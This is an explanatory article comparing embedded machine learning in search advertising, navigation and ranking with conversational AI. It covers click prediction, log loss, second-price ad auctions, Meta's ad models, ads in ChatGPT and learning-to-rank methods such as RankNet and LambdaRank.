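# Machine learning inside advertising, search and navigation, and why people notice it less than chatbots

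## What embedded machine learning and conversational AI have in common

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Advertising platforms, search engines and navigation apps have depended on it for many years. Their machine learning is embedded, meaning that it runs inside a service people use for some other purpose, such as buying something or getting to an appointment, and users never address it. Conversational AI is a system that users address in ordinary language and that replies in ordinary language. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

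Embedded machine learning and conversational AI both count as artificial intelligence under a broad definition, such as "non-human program or model that can solve sophisticated tasks" in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. Machine learning is formally a branch of AI, though Google notes that some organisations now use the two terms interchangeably. Everyday usage is narrower, since people tend to think of chatbots first and to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is common (the "AI effect").

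### One hour, four models

Suppose a knitter types "yarn for sale" into a search engine. Before the results appear, one learned model ranks the matching web pages, and another estimates how likely the knitter is to click each advertisement that might go beside them. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), which describes the click model behind Google's search advertising, uses the same query as an example, in which the model might estimate a 15.3% chance of a click for one yarn shop and 10.4% for another. When the knitter then opens a news page, a third model helps choose the banner at the top.

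At half past ten, the knitter drives to the shop. According to Google's 2020 description, the navigation app shows the driver the route, whether traffic is heavy or light, the travel time and the arrival time. A fourth model supplies the times. By eleven, the knitter has typed three words and has not addressed any of the four models.

### What a model learns from

A model here is a formula with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights using a record of past cases, called the training data. Each case has features, the information the service had beforehand, and a label, which records what happened next. For a search advertisement, the features include the words of the query and the wording of the advertisement, and the label is 1 for a click and 0 for none. For arrival times, *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) uses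 as features the recent speeds on each stretch of road and the average speeds for that hour and weekday over the previous 17 weeks. The label is the number of seconds that a real trip over the stretch took.

A feature can be as blunt as a yes-or-no entry for whether the user has installed Netflix, an example from *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016). Engineers can also join two entries into a single feature, such as "has Netflix, and is now looking at Pandora", so that the model can give that combination its own weight. *A Reliable Effective Terascale Linear Learning System* (2011) has an example similar to the banner in the knitter's hour, in which one joint feature marks an advertisement from the broker E*Trade on Yahoo's finance pages. Each case in that paper was a list of nearly 17 million zeros and ones, with only about a hundred ones.

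Lists like that don't show how any website or word is related to another. An embedding is a shorter list of numbers that stands for a user, a word, an advertisement or a road, and training adjusts the numbers so that things that behave alike end up with similar lists. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues gave each road segment an embedding of 16 numbers. Removing the embeddings for segments and longer stretches raised the typical error on a stretch in New York only slightly, from 36.9 to 37.6 seconds. Language models also start with an embedding for every word or piece of a word.

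Companies often use an A/B test to find out whether a new model is better than the old one. This is an experiment on the live service in which randomly chosen users get the changed version. Choosing users at random lets companies draw conclusions about what the change caused. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on Twitter in which one group of users saw posts in reverse chronological order and another saw a personalised selection. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, those of mainstream right-wing parties more than those of the left.

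### The cycle

Advertising, search and navigation services all run the same loop. Each service logs what people do, and engineers train a model on the log. When a new request comes in, the model scores the options and the service acts on the scores. The service then logs the outcome, which becomes training data for the next version of the model.

The advertising system of Shenma, a Chinese mobile search engine, is fairly typical. According to *Deep Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2019), the system continuously logs which advertisements appeared and which were clicked. Engineers train a model on a large batch of these logs and periodically update it with recent ones. When a request arrives, a server looks up the user's past clicks, the model scores the candidate advertisements, and the highest scorers go on the page. In navigation, the logged outcome is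 how long the trip took, and in search it includes which result the user opened.

Retraining has to be frequent because the answers change. Anil and colleagues point out that an expected click rate of 15.3% can change, whereas the correct translation of a sentence is more or less fixed. Their model goes through the log once, in chronological order, and continues as new cases arrive. For each case, it first makes a prediction, which the engineers record as a test, and only then updates its weights using that case.

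The labels are not always reliable. A click may come a minute, an hour or even a day after the advertisement appears, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains using Twitter as an example. Waiting for late clicks leaves the model out of date, but training without waiting means that some advertisements are labelled as not clicked when they will be clicked later. Clicks are also rare, so Anil and colleagues save computing by discarding many of the cases without a click. They give the remaining no-click cases extra weight to keep the predicted click rates accurate.

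The loop also creates a problem because each model helps produce the data for its successor. An advertisement that scores too low to appear can never get the click that would correct its score. Pedreschi and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in social media, online shops, navigation and generative AI, where users' choices train the model and the model influences their next choices. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that such interventions often have no untreated control group, since nearly everyone uses the service. Pedreschi and colleagues also note that the data available to researchers usually show what users chose but not what the system had just recommended, and that nobody outside the platforms knows how often they retrain their models.

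### Recognition and reconstruction

The models in this loop do two different jobs. Pattern recognition means assigning a label or a score to an input based on regularities in past data. In click prediction, for example, a model takes a query and an advertisement and estimates the probability of a click. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013) filed *Ad Click Prediction*, an earlier paper on Google's search advertising, under "Pattern Recognition" in the standard subject index of computer science.

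Reconstruction means filling in missing data from known data. Navigation needs it constantly, because at any moment many roads have no phone on them to report a speed. In *Multi-output Gaussian processes for crowdsourced traffic data imputation*, Rodrigues, Henrickson and Pereira (2018) took six months of speeds that Google had derived from phones on 13 road segments in Copenhagen, deleted half of the readings at random, and tested how well several methods could restore them. On one main road, where traffic averaged 23 km/h, repeating the last known speed gave an average error of 4.2 km/h. A model that used the road's own daily pattern cut the error to 2.4 km/h. When the model also used data from the next segment along the road, the error fell to 1.9 km/h.

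Random deletion is an easy test, though, because a reading from a few minutes earlier or later usually survives. In real data, missing readings come in runs and are more likely in some traffic conditions than in others. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore repeated the test with long gaps covering about half of the data. The lowest error on the same road was then 2.3 km/h, and their method still beat the alternatives.

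Google's own services face the same shortage. Google tells developers that its predictions rely more on historical data where roads have few live signals. Another remedy is to pool observations from many roads and learn one relationship between traffic volume and speed. *Scalable Learning of Segment-Level Traffic Congestion Functions* (2024) found that on highways, but not on arterial roads, this worked better than a separate model for each segment. Patterns from one city street therefore probably do not transfer easily to another.

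A language model's basic task is to continue a text, which is a kind of reconstruction, but it does this by scoring every possible next piece of text, which resembles recognition. Reconstruction and recognition describe what a model is for, and the underlying mathematics can be the same for both.

### Paying for surprise

Counting right and wrong answers is a poor way to train a click model. Google gives the example of a model that predicts "no" every day for a century, misses all 25 occurrences of a rare event, and still scores 99.93% for accuracy. Clicks pose the same problem in a milder form. Engineers therefore ask the model for a probability and penalise it according to how little probability it gave to what actually happened. The usual penalty, which McMahan and colleagues used, is the log loss:

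loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, y is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, and ln is the natural logarithm. Either y or 1 − y is always zero, so only one of the formula's two terms counts toward the loss. If p is 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91, when the user clicks, and −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, when the user does not.

It may look as if a model could escape the large penalty by always predicting a little high, or save on the small one by predicting almost zero. The averages show why neither works. Suppose that 2 showings in 100 really do lead to a click:

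| Predicted probability | Loss if clicked | Loss if not clicked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.149 |

Predicting the true click rate gives the lowest average loss. Training moves the prediction towards that rate by adjusting the weights in small steps. In the simple model of McMahan and colleagues, the correction to the weight of each feature present in a case is proportional to p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a click and y is 1 for a click and 0 for a miss. At p = 0.02, a miss pushes the weights down by 0.02 units and a click pushes them up by 0.98, which is 49 times as much. If misses are 49 times as common as clicks, the pushes cancel and the prediction stays at 0.02.

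A large language model learns from the same kind of penalty. It is trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. If that probability was 0.02, the loss is 3.91, as with the click. The click formula is the same rule with only two possible outcomes.

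The similarity has limits. Chatbot makers train their models further, for instance on people's ratings of different answers, and next-token loss does not describe that stage. Not every embedded model uses log loss, either. Travel time is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome, so Derrow-Pinion and colleagues penalised the gap between predicted and actual seconds. Their penalty grows with the square of the error up to 400 seconds and more slowly beyond that, which keeps a few highly unusual journeys from dominating the training.

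### Where they differ

Embedded models and language models differ most obviously in the range of tasks they can do. Google's click model can only estimate clicks and could not summarise the advertisements it scores. A single language model can translate, explain, write software and, with access to other programs, carry out long tasks.

Embedded models also differ from chatbots in their output. An embedded model usually produces a number for other software to use, and the user sees only the result, such as an order of links, a banner or a line on a map, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) stress that a chatbot commonly gives one composed answer, while a search engine lists sources for the reader to compare.

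Search is a borderline case of a user addressing a model, because the user types words into a box. But the knitter was asking for yarn from a search engine, which returned a list, and the click model received the query only as one of its features.

A program can also hold a conversation without machine learning. ELIZA, the therapist program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used simple pattern-matching and no training data. Users credited it with understanding even though they knew what it was, and Ghosh and colleagues read this as early evidence of the power of the conversational form.

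### From paid clicks to ChatGPT

In 1998, the search company GoTo.com began to auction places in its results and charge advertisers for each click. Bids set the order, so the system needed no prediction. That changed in 2002, when Google began to weigh an advertisement's click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) along with its bid. Google launched Google Maps in 2005, and from 2009 it used the movement of users' phones to estimate traffic on ordinary streets.

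In the 2010s, embedded machine learning changed mostly in scale. The 2011 system with the E*Trade feature learned from 2.3 billion examples. Two years later, McMahan and colleagues described models with billions of weights. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) combined decision trees with logistic regression, the simple method behind the worked example above. Facebook had over 750 million daily users and a million advertisers by then. Logistic regression was still widely used in 2016, when neural networks were beginning to be used alongside it. By September 2020, people were driving over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps, according to Google.

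Anil and colleagues presented a click model at a workshop in Seattle on 23 September 2022. It had been trained on more than a hundred billion examples and made well over a hundred thousand predictions a second. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks later, on 30 November. According to Ghosh and colleagues, that release established conversation as the public's image of AI, and by late 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users.

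## How advertising systems decide which advertisement to show

Two of the four models in the knitter's hour helped choose advertisements. Each handled one step of a process that takes a fraction of a second, from when a page starts to load to when an advertisement appears. The steps are much the same at Google, at Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and, since 2026, inside ChatGPT. First, software picks a manageable set of candidates from all the available advertisements. A learned model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Finally, an auction combines those predictions with the advertisers' bids to decide which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays.

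### From page load to display

Suppose the knitter opens Instagram that evening and the app has a slot to fill between two posts. Tens of millions of advertisements could go there, according to Selzee's *Meta Andromeda*, a guide for advertisers. The whole process has to finish within milliseconds, which is far too little time to make a careful prediction for each one.

Retrieval, the first step, is therefore quick and rough, and cuts the tens of millions of advertisements to a few thousand. A common method gives the user and every advertisement an embedding, then keeps the advertisements whose embeddings are closest to the user's. Retrieval is easier for search engines because the query already narrows the choice. In the Google system that McMahan and colleagues described in 2013, software matched the query to keywords that advertisers had chosen.

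An advertisement dropped during retrieval never reaches the auction, however much the advertiser bids. Engineers therefore track recall, the share of advertisements worth showing that retrieval keeps.

The service next ranks the remaining candidates. Because only a few thousand are left, it can use a slower model with many more features. For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of a click or of a conversion, meaning a purchase, a sign-up or another action the advertiser wants. The service then runs the auction, shows the winning advertisement between the two posts, and logs what the knitter does.

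### The auction

In search advertising, advertisers usually bid an amount per click and pay only if a click happens. The search engine earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out in the talk that went with their paper, so the highest bid is not always the best offer. The usual solution, which *How Google Determines Which Ads You See* explains for a general audience, is to rank the candidates by expected revenue:

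expected revenue per 1,000 showings = 1,000 × bid per click × predicted probability of a click

Suppose advertiser A bids $2.00 a click and the model predicts that 1% of showings will lead to a click. A thousand showings should bring 10 clicks and $20. Advertiser B bids $0.80, but the model predicts 3%, which means 30 clicks and $24. B wins, although its bid is less than half of A's.

B does not pay its full bid, though. Under a quality-weighted second-price rule, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won:

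price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted click rate) ÷ winner's predicted click rate

B had to match A's $20 per thousand showings. With 30 clicks expected from those showings, that comes to about $0.67 a click. A higher predicted click rate lowers the price per click, so at a predicted 4% B would pay $0.50.

The rule also removes the reason to bid low when a page has only one slot. Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to B. If B bids $0.70, it still wins and still pays $0.67. If it bids $0.60, the expected revenue from its ad falls to $18, and it loses a slot it could have had for less than the clicks are worth to it. With several slots on a page, an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding less and taking a lower position.

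Advertisers who care about sales can enter the same auction, because the system uses its predictions to convert every bid to an expected value per thousand showings. If an advertiser bids $40 per sale and the predicted chance that a showing leads to a sale is 0.07%, its bid is worth $28 per thousand showings and would beat both A and B.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

The auction multiplies each predicted click probability by the advertiser's bid, so the size of the predictions matters as well as the order in which they rank the advertisements. The predictions need to be calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the showings for which a calibrated model predicts a 2% chance of a click, about 2 in 100 lead to one.

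Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 1.5% click rate for A when the true rate is still 1%. The platform's expected revenue from A rises to $30, so A wins and pays $1.60 a click ($24 ÷ 15). But a thousand showings bring A only 10 clicks. The platform collects $16 instead of $20, B loses its slot, and users see an advertisement that they click a third as often. Only A gains, because it pays $1.60 for clicks worth $2.00 to it.

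| Predictions (true rates: A 1%, B 3%) | Winner | Price per click | Actual clicks per 1,000 | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1%, B 3% | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |
| A 1.5%, B 3% | A | $1.60 | 10 | $16 |
| A 1.5%, B 4.5% | B | $0.67 | 30 | $20 |
| A 2%, B 2% | A | $0.80 | 10 | $8 |

An error that inflates every prediction by the same factor does no harm here, as the row with A at 1.5% and B at 4.5% shows. It matters when another advertiser pays per showing. Suppose C offers $25 per thousand showings. With correct predictions, C wins because B is worth only $24, and C pays $24. With inflated predictions, B appears to be worth $36, so it wins but brings in only $20.

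The most costly row is the one where the model predicts 2% for both advertisements. If A and B appear equally often, 2% is the right average, but the model does not distinguish between them. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* measured calibration as the ratio of expected clicks to actual clicks, and this model would score a perfect 1 on that measure.

Engineers therefore also need to measure how well the predictions rank showings by their chance of a click. McMahan and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen showing with a click had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen showing without one. A model that always predicts 2% gets an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. But AUC doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, since multiplying every prediction by 1.5 leaves it unchanged.

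The auction also makes calibration harder. Among thousands of candidates, some predictions are too high and some too low by chance, and the advertisements with predictions that are too high are more likely to win. A model's predictions can therefore be right on average across all the candidates but too high for the advertisements that users see.

### Click models from 2013 to 2019

McMahan and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up the weights of the features present in a case and converts the sum into a probability. They chose this simple model so that it could be enormous and still make many billions of predictions a day.

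Their largest reported gain came from changing how fast each weight learns. The standard method shrinks the training steps for all the weights together as time passes. A weight for a common word has settled by then, but a weight for a rare brand name may have had only a few corrections. McMahan and colleagues compared this to flipping ten coins unequally often and growing equally sure about all of them. They gave each weight its own step size:

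step size = α ÷ (β + √(sum of the squares of that weight's past corrections))

Engineers tune the constants α and β. With β at 1, a weight whose squared corrections add up to 9 is adjusted at a quarter of its starting rate, and one whose total has reached 9,801 at a hundredth. The change cut AucLoss (1 minus AUC) by 11.2%, in a system where engineers considered a 1% cut large.

Much of the other work aimed to reduce memory use. In some models, half the distinct features occurred only once in billions of cases. A filter that ignored a feature until it had appeared more than twice cut training memory by 66% and raised AucLoss by 0.008%. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 cut the memory for weights by 75%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

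A weakness of logistic regression is that engineers have to invent joint features, such as the E*Trade one, by hand. The 2014 Facebook paper describes using decision trees to create some of these features automatically. A tree sorts each case by a series of questions, perhaps whether the user has clicked anything this week and then whether the advertisement is for clothing, until the case reaches an end point, which becomes a yes-or-no feature for the logistic regression. The combination outperformed either method alone by over 3%. Having the right features mattered most, though, especially those that recorded the history of the user or the advertisement.

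Ling, Deng and colleagues write in *Model Ensemble for Click Prediction in Bing Search Ads* that a 0.1% gain in the accuracy of click predictions would yield hundreds of millions of dollars in additional earnings for Microsoft's search engine. The best of the eight model combinations they tested joined neural networks to decision trees.

Facebook's researchers then published a neural network built for this kind of data, the deep learning recommendation model (DLRM), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov et al., 2019). DLRM uses embeddings to represent categories, such as which page a user follows, and a small neural network to turn numbers, such as the user's age, into a list of the same length as each embedding. It then compares the lists in pairs by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

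Suppose the knitter's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), a yarn advertisement's is (0.8, 0.2) and a tyre advertisement's is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the knitter a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 with the yarn advertisement and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 with the tyre advertisement. The system can learn the weight of a hand-made joint feature only from cases in which that exact pair occurred, but embeddings can give a sensible score to a user and an advertisement that have never appeared together, because the system learned each embedding from other pairings.

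On a public set of click logs, DLRM was slightly more accurate than an earlier neural network, without much tuning of either. Its design and the code Facebook released with it probably contributed more to its influence than this small gain in accuracy. DLRM needs a lot of memory because every category has its own row of numbers. *Supporting Massive DLRM Inference Through Software Defined Memory* (2021) attempts to deal with the large tables that result.

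### Andromeda and GEM

DLRM still depended on features designed by people. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) reports that the company's advertising system had thousands of them, and describes a deeper problem: DLRM could not use the order of events. Looking at knitting patterns, then needles, then yarn suggests a project under way, which a count of three visits to craft pages would miss. Meta began to train models directly on the sequence of each person's actions, using methods from language processing.

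In December 2024, Meta also announced a new retrieval system called Andromeda (Meta, 2024). Jon Loomer's *Meta Andromeda*, written for advertisers, links it to a surge of new advertisements from Meta's automated tools and generative AI, which the old retrieval system could not handle. According to Selzee, Meta reported a 6% gain in recall and, "on selected segments", an 8% gain in advertisement quality.

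Meta uses its Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, mostly to improve the smaller models that rank advertisements. Meta (2025) described GEM as a foundation model, meaning one large model that many others draw on, and as similar in scale to a large language model. Running it for every slot would be slow and expensive, so Meta transfers what it has learned to the smaller models. The standard method is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the predictions of a large one. Meta's version was twice as effective as the standard one, according to the summary in ZenML's *Foundation Model for Ads Recommendation at Scale* (2025). By August 2026, Meta was training GEM on several thousand of the latest chips, according to its *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026).

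A second way round the time limit is to do the slow work in advance. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a design in which a large model processes thousands of a person's past clicks, views and purchases before any slot opens, and stores the result as an embedding. When a slot opens, a faster model combines that embedding with the person's latest actions and the candidate advertisements. The faster model uses attention, the central mechanism in language models, to weigh past actions against each candidate. A visit to a yarn shop would count for much more if the advertisement were for knitting needles than if it were for tyres.

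The drawback of dividing the work is that the large model has to run without knowing which advertisements will be candidates, since otherwise its output could not be reused. Meta found that extra computing brought steeper gains in the fast model, which has only milliseconds to run, than in the large one, which can keep growing.

Meta measured those gains by normalised entropy, which is the model's average log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall click rate. In the earlier example of 2 clicks per 100 showings, always predicting 2% gave a loss of 0.098, so a model with a loss of 0.088 would have a normalised entropy of about 0.90. On real advertising traffic, each doubling of computation improved this measure by roughly the same amount, a pattern also seen in language models. Histories that mixed views, clicks and purchases worked better than histories of a single kind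 of action.

Meta also uses features taken from the advertisement's content, which help most when the advertisement or the advertiser is new and has few clicks to learn from.

It is harder to establish how much all this improved advertising. BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* reports that Meta credited GEM with about 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's feed for the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026, Meta put the cumulative gain from sequence learning and "broader model innovations" at 6% more conversions on Instagram, and 3% more conversions and 3.5% more advertisement clicks on Facebook. Adding the two sets of figures together could count the same improvements twice.

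Meta's August post does not give margins of error or test lengths, and it does not separate the effect of sequences from that of the other changes. A conversion that follows an advertisement might also have happened without it. Ruling that out requires a comparison with a randomly chosen group of people who do not see the advertisement, and Meta does not describe one in the post.

The older papers have the same limit, because companies choose what to publish. McMahan and colleagues gave relative changes in error but not click rates. They also included a section on ideas that failed, which product announcements rarely do. The technical descriptions are probably reliable, since engineers elsewhere can test the methods on their own data. The business results are best read as the gains that companies chose to report.

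### What advertisers still choose

In 2013, an advertiser on Google chose keywords, wrote the text and set a price for a click. In Performance Max, an automated campaign type that Google introduced in 2021, the advertiser supplies only a goal, a budget, and some texts, images and videos. Google's models set the bid in each auction, assemble the advertisement and choose where it runs, such as in search, on YouTube or in Gmail.

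Meta has moved the same way with its Advantage+ tools. An advertiser who wanted to reach knitters used to select people with an interest in knitting. In April 2025, in a passage that Loomer quotes, Meta told advertisers that the focus had moved "from niche targeting to creative diversification". This means supplying many different advertisements and using the models to predict who will respond to each. Andromeda itself has no settings for advertisers to adjust, according to Selzee.

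Advertisers can still influence the system in a less obvious way, through the data they send back. When a shop reports its sales to Meta, Meta's models use those sales as training labels. If the shop reports every newsletter sign-up as a conversion, the models will show its ads to people who are likely to sign up for newsletters.

The most important thing the model determines is who sees the advertisement. Outside tests have shown that it can skew the audience by sex or race even when the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

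### Advertisements in chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT but keep its $20 and $200 monthly plans ad-free (Fortune, *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It began testing the advertisements on 9 February with adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand showings and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*.

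The test quickly grew into an ordinary advertising platform. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced bidding per click and a tool that let businesses buy advertisements themselves. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Early in the year, *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Google was also experimenting with advertisements in chatbots.

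The process for choosing a ChatGPT advertisement closely resembles Instagram's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes ChatGPT's process. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings and uses these to find possible matches. A language model trained for the purpose then processes the chat and selects candidates. After checks on relevance, likely engagement, policy and budget, an auction sets placement and price. A final check removes any advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late, and another model writes a neutral introduction for the placement.

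OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and second-price, the same type as the one B won. The page suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. At the original price of $60 per thousand showings, an advertiser would pay $4 a click only if 15 of every thousand showings led to a click.

OpenAI also sells campaigns that are optimized for sales but billed by the click, so the advertiser bears the cost if the model's predictions are poorly calibrated. Suppose a sale is worth $40 to a shop and a model predicts that 5% of clicks will lead to one. A click is then worth an estimated $2. If only 4% of clicks lead to a sale, a shop paying $2 per click spends $50 on each sale.

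As on Meta, advertisers choose the budget, the bid and the advertisement, while OpenAI controls delivery. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant, but these "context hints" don't guarantee placement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now automatically change headlines, resize images and translate text, which not all advertisers are comfortable with.

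A person using ChatGPT writes to one model, while several others choose an advertisement to show below the answer. The person never writes to those other models, so they are embedded machine learning, like the click model behind a search page, even though some are language models.

Companies also use chatbot conversations to choose advertisements. OpenAI uses the current chat and, for users who have personalisation switched on, some signals from the rest of their use of ChatGPT. Advertisers receive totals, not the conversations. Meta announced in October 2025 that conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, would help to personalise posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram from that December. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may later see advertisements for boots. A long chat can reveal more than a three-word search query, such as the user's budget, deadline and reason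 for buying.

OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes partly supports this by describing advertising models and code that are separate from those that write the replies. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* relays the objection that users cannot check whether answers favour some products, because they have no access to the training data or methods. Researchers could compare answers to the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, but this would miss any bias present in both.

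Advertisements are also starting to include conversational AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an advertisement chat with an AI agent that a business has paid for.

It is unclear whether advertising in ChatGPT works for the businesses that buy it. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that the advertisements drew clicks at a reasonable rate, some of them in conversations about unrelated topics, but that problems arose after users clicked. Later that month, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results. Several days afterwards, OpenAI announced that its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The complaints and the revenue are compatible,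 since revenue measures what advertisers spend and many of them were still trying the service out.

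## How search engines learn to rank pages

Search engines select unpaid links in much the same stages as the advertisements beside them, starting with a quick first cut and moving to slower models. Because nobody bids on these links, the search engine only has to put them in the right order and does not need a calibrated probability for each one. For a long time, engineers ranked links mostly with formulas they wrote themselves.

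### From crawl to results page

A search engine does most of its work before the knitter types "yarn for sale". Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Google keeps its copies in a repository called Docjoins, which covers public pages its crawler has visited in the last few months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a ruling in the antitrust case *United States v. Google*, blacks out the number of pages, but it includes a Google document that describes a public collection of just over three billion pages as "much smaller".

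The search engine turns the copies into an index that, like the index of a book, lists the pages where each word appears. If "yarn" is on pages 3, 8 and 21 and "sale" is on pages 8, 15 and 21, only pages 8 and 21 contain both. The engine retrieves pages largely by comparing such lists, as Google's vice-president of search explained in testimony reported in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*.

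Word matching alone would miss a shop that sells "skeins of wool" when someone searches for "yarn" and the shop's page never uses that word. Google therefore also uses embeddings to find pages close to the query in meaning, much as an advertising system matches advertisements to users.

Retrieval can still leave tens of thousands of pages. According to Nayak, Google then uses signals to cut them to several hundred. A signal is a number that describes a page or its fit with the query, such as how often the query's words appear in the title. In the last stage, called re-ranking, slower models score the remaining pages again and can change their order.

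### Signals that engineers built

The best-known early signal is PageRank, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, published in 1998. A page gets a high PageRank if other pages with high PageRanks link to it. Page and Brin wrote the rule for calculating the score themselves, so PageRank is not machine learning.

In February 2025, the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim told an expert witness in the antitrust case that almost every signal was still hand-built. The exceptions were RankBrain and DeepRank, which use language models, according to the Justice Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). To build a signal, engineers look at data, choose a function such as an S-shaped curve, and set its threshold.

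"By hand" is a loose description, though. For most signals, Google uses regression on page content, clicks and human raters' labels, according to Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*. Regression fits weights to past cases, so under a broad definition many of these signals are learned too. Kim's distinction is therefore between signals that an engineer can read and adjust and models that are hard to interpret. Google prefers signals engineers can read because they know what to fix when something breaks.

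The traditional and learned signals overlap in what they measure. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals, according to another Justice Department exhibit. Using the traditional and learned versions together gave better results.

### Learning an order from pairs

A model needs examples of good and bad results to learn how to rank pages. Search companies pay people to grade pages for particular queries, often on a scale from 0 to 4. A "pointwise" method trains the model to predict each page's grade separately. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* contrasts this with "pairwise" methods, which train the model to put two pages for the same query in the right order.

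RankNet, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2005, is a pairwise method. The model gives page i a score s_i and page j a score s_j, then turns the difference into a probability that i belongs above j:

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

With scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1 ÷ 1.37, or 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the probability depends only on the difference.

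Training uses the log loss from click prediction, applied to pairs. Each pair pushes the better page's score up and the worse page's score down, by an amount equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong order:

| Score of the better page | Score of the worse page | Probability of the right order | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
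| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

In *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) compares these pushes to little arrows attached to the pages. A page belongs to many pairs, and adding up all its arrows before changing any weights made training much faster.

RankNet penalizes a mistake at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top. Burges illustrates this weakness with a list that has 13 wrongly ordered pairs. Moving one relevant page from first place to fourth adds three errors, and moving another up five places removes five. The new list has 11 errors, so it is better by RankNet's measure, but most people look mainly at the first few results and would find it worse.

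Researchers therefore often judge a list by normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which gives more weight to the top. A page with grade g in position k contributes

(2^g − 1) ÷ log₂(1 + k)

and dividing the total by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1. Before that division, a page with the top grade of 4 is worth 15 in first place and about 9.5 in second. Swapping it with a worthless page in second place therefore costs 5.5. The same swap between ninth and tenth place costs only 0.18.

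Engineers cannot train a model on NDCG directly with the usual small steps. A slight change in the weights normally leaves the order of pages unchanged, so NDCG stays flat until two pages trade places, then jumps. LambdaRank, the successor to RankNet, avoids this problem by multiplying RankNet's push for each pair by the change in NDCG that swapping the two pages would cause. With equal score gaps, the pair in first and second place gets about 31 times the push of the pair in ninth and tenth.

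The researchers chose this rule because it worked in experiments, then tested whether it maximised NDCG. Burges describes nudging a trained model's weights in random directions and checking that NDCG falls each time. If 459 directions in a row bring no improvement, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all directions would improve NDCG.

LambdaMART uses the same pushes to build decision trees. The current trees score the pages, and the pushes show which scores should rise or fall. The next tree learns to predict those pushes from the pages' features. LambdaMART then adds that tree's output to the scores and repeats the cycle. A combination of LambdaMART models won Track 1 of Yahoo's ranking contest in 2010.

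### Learning from clicks

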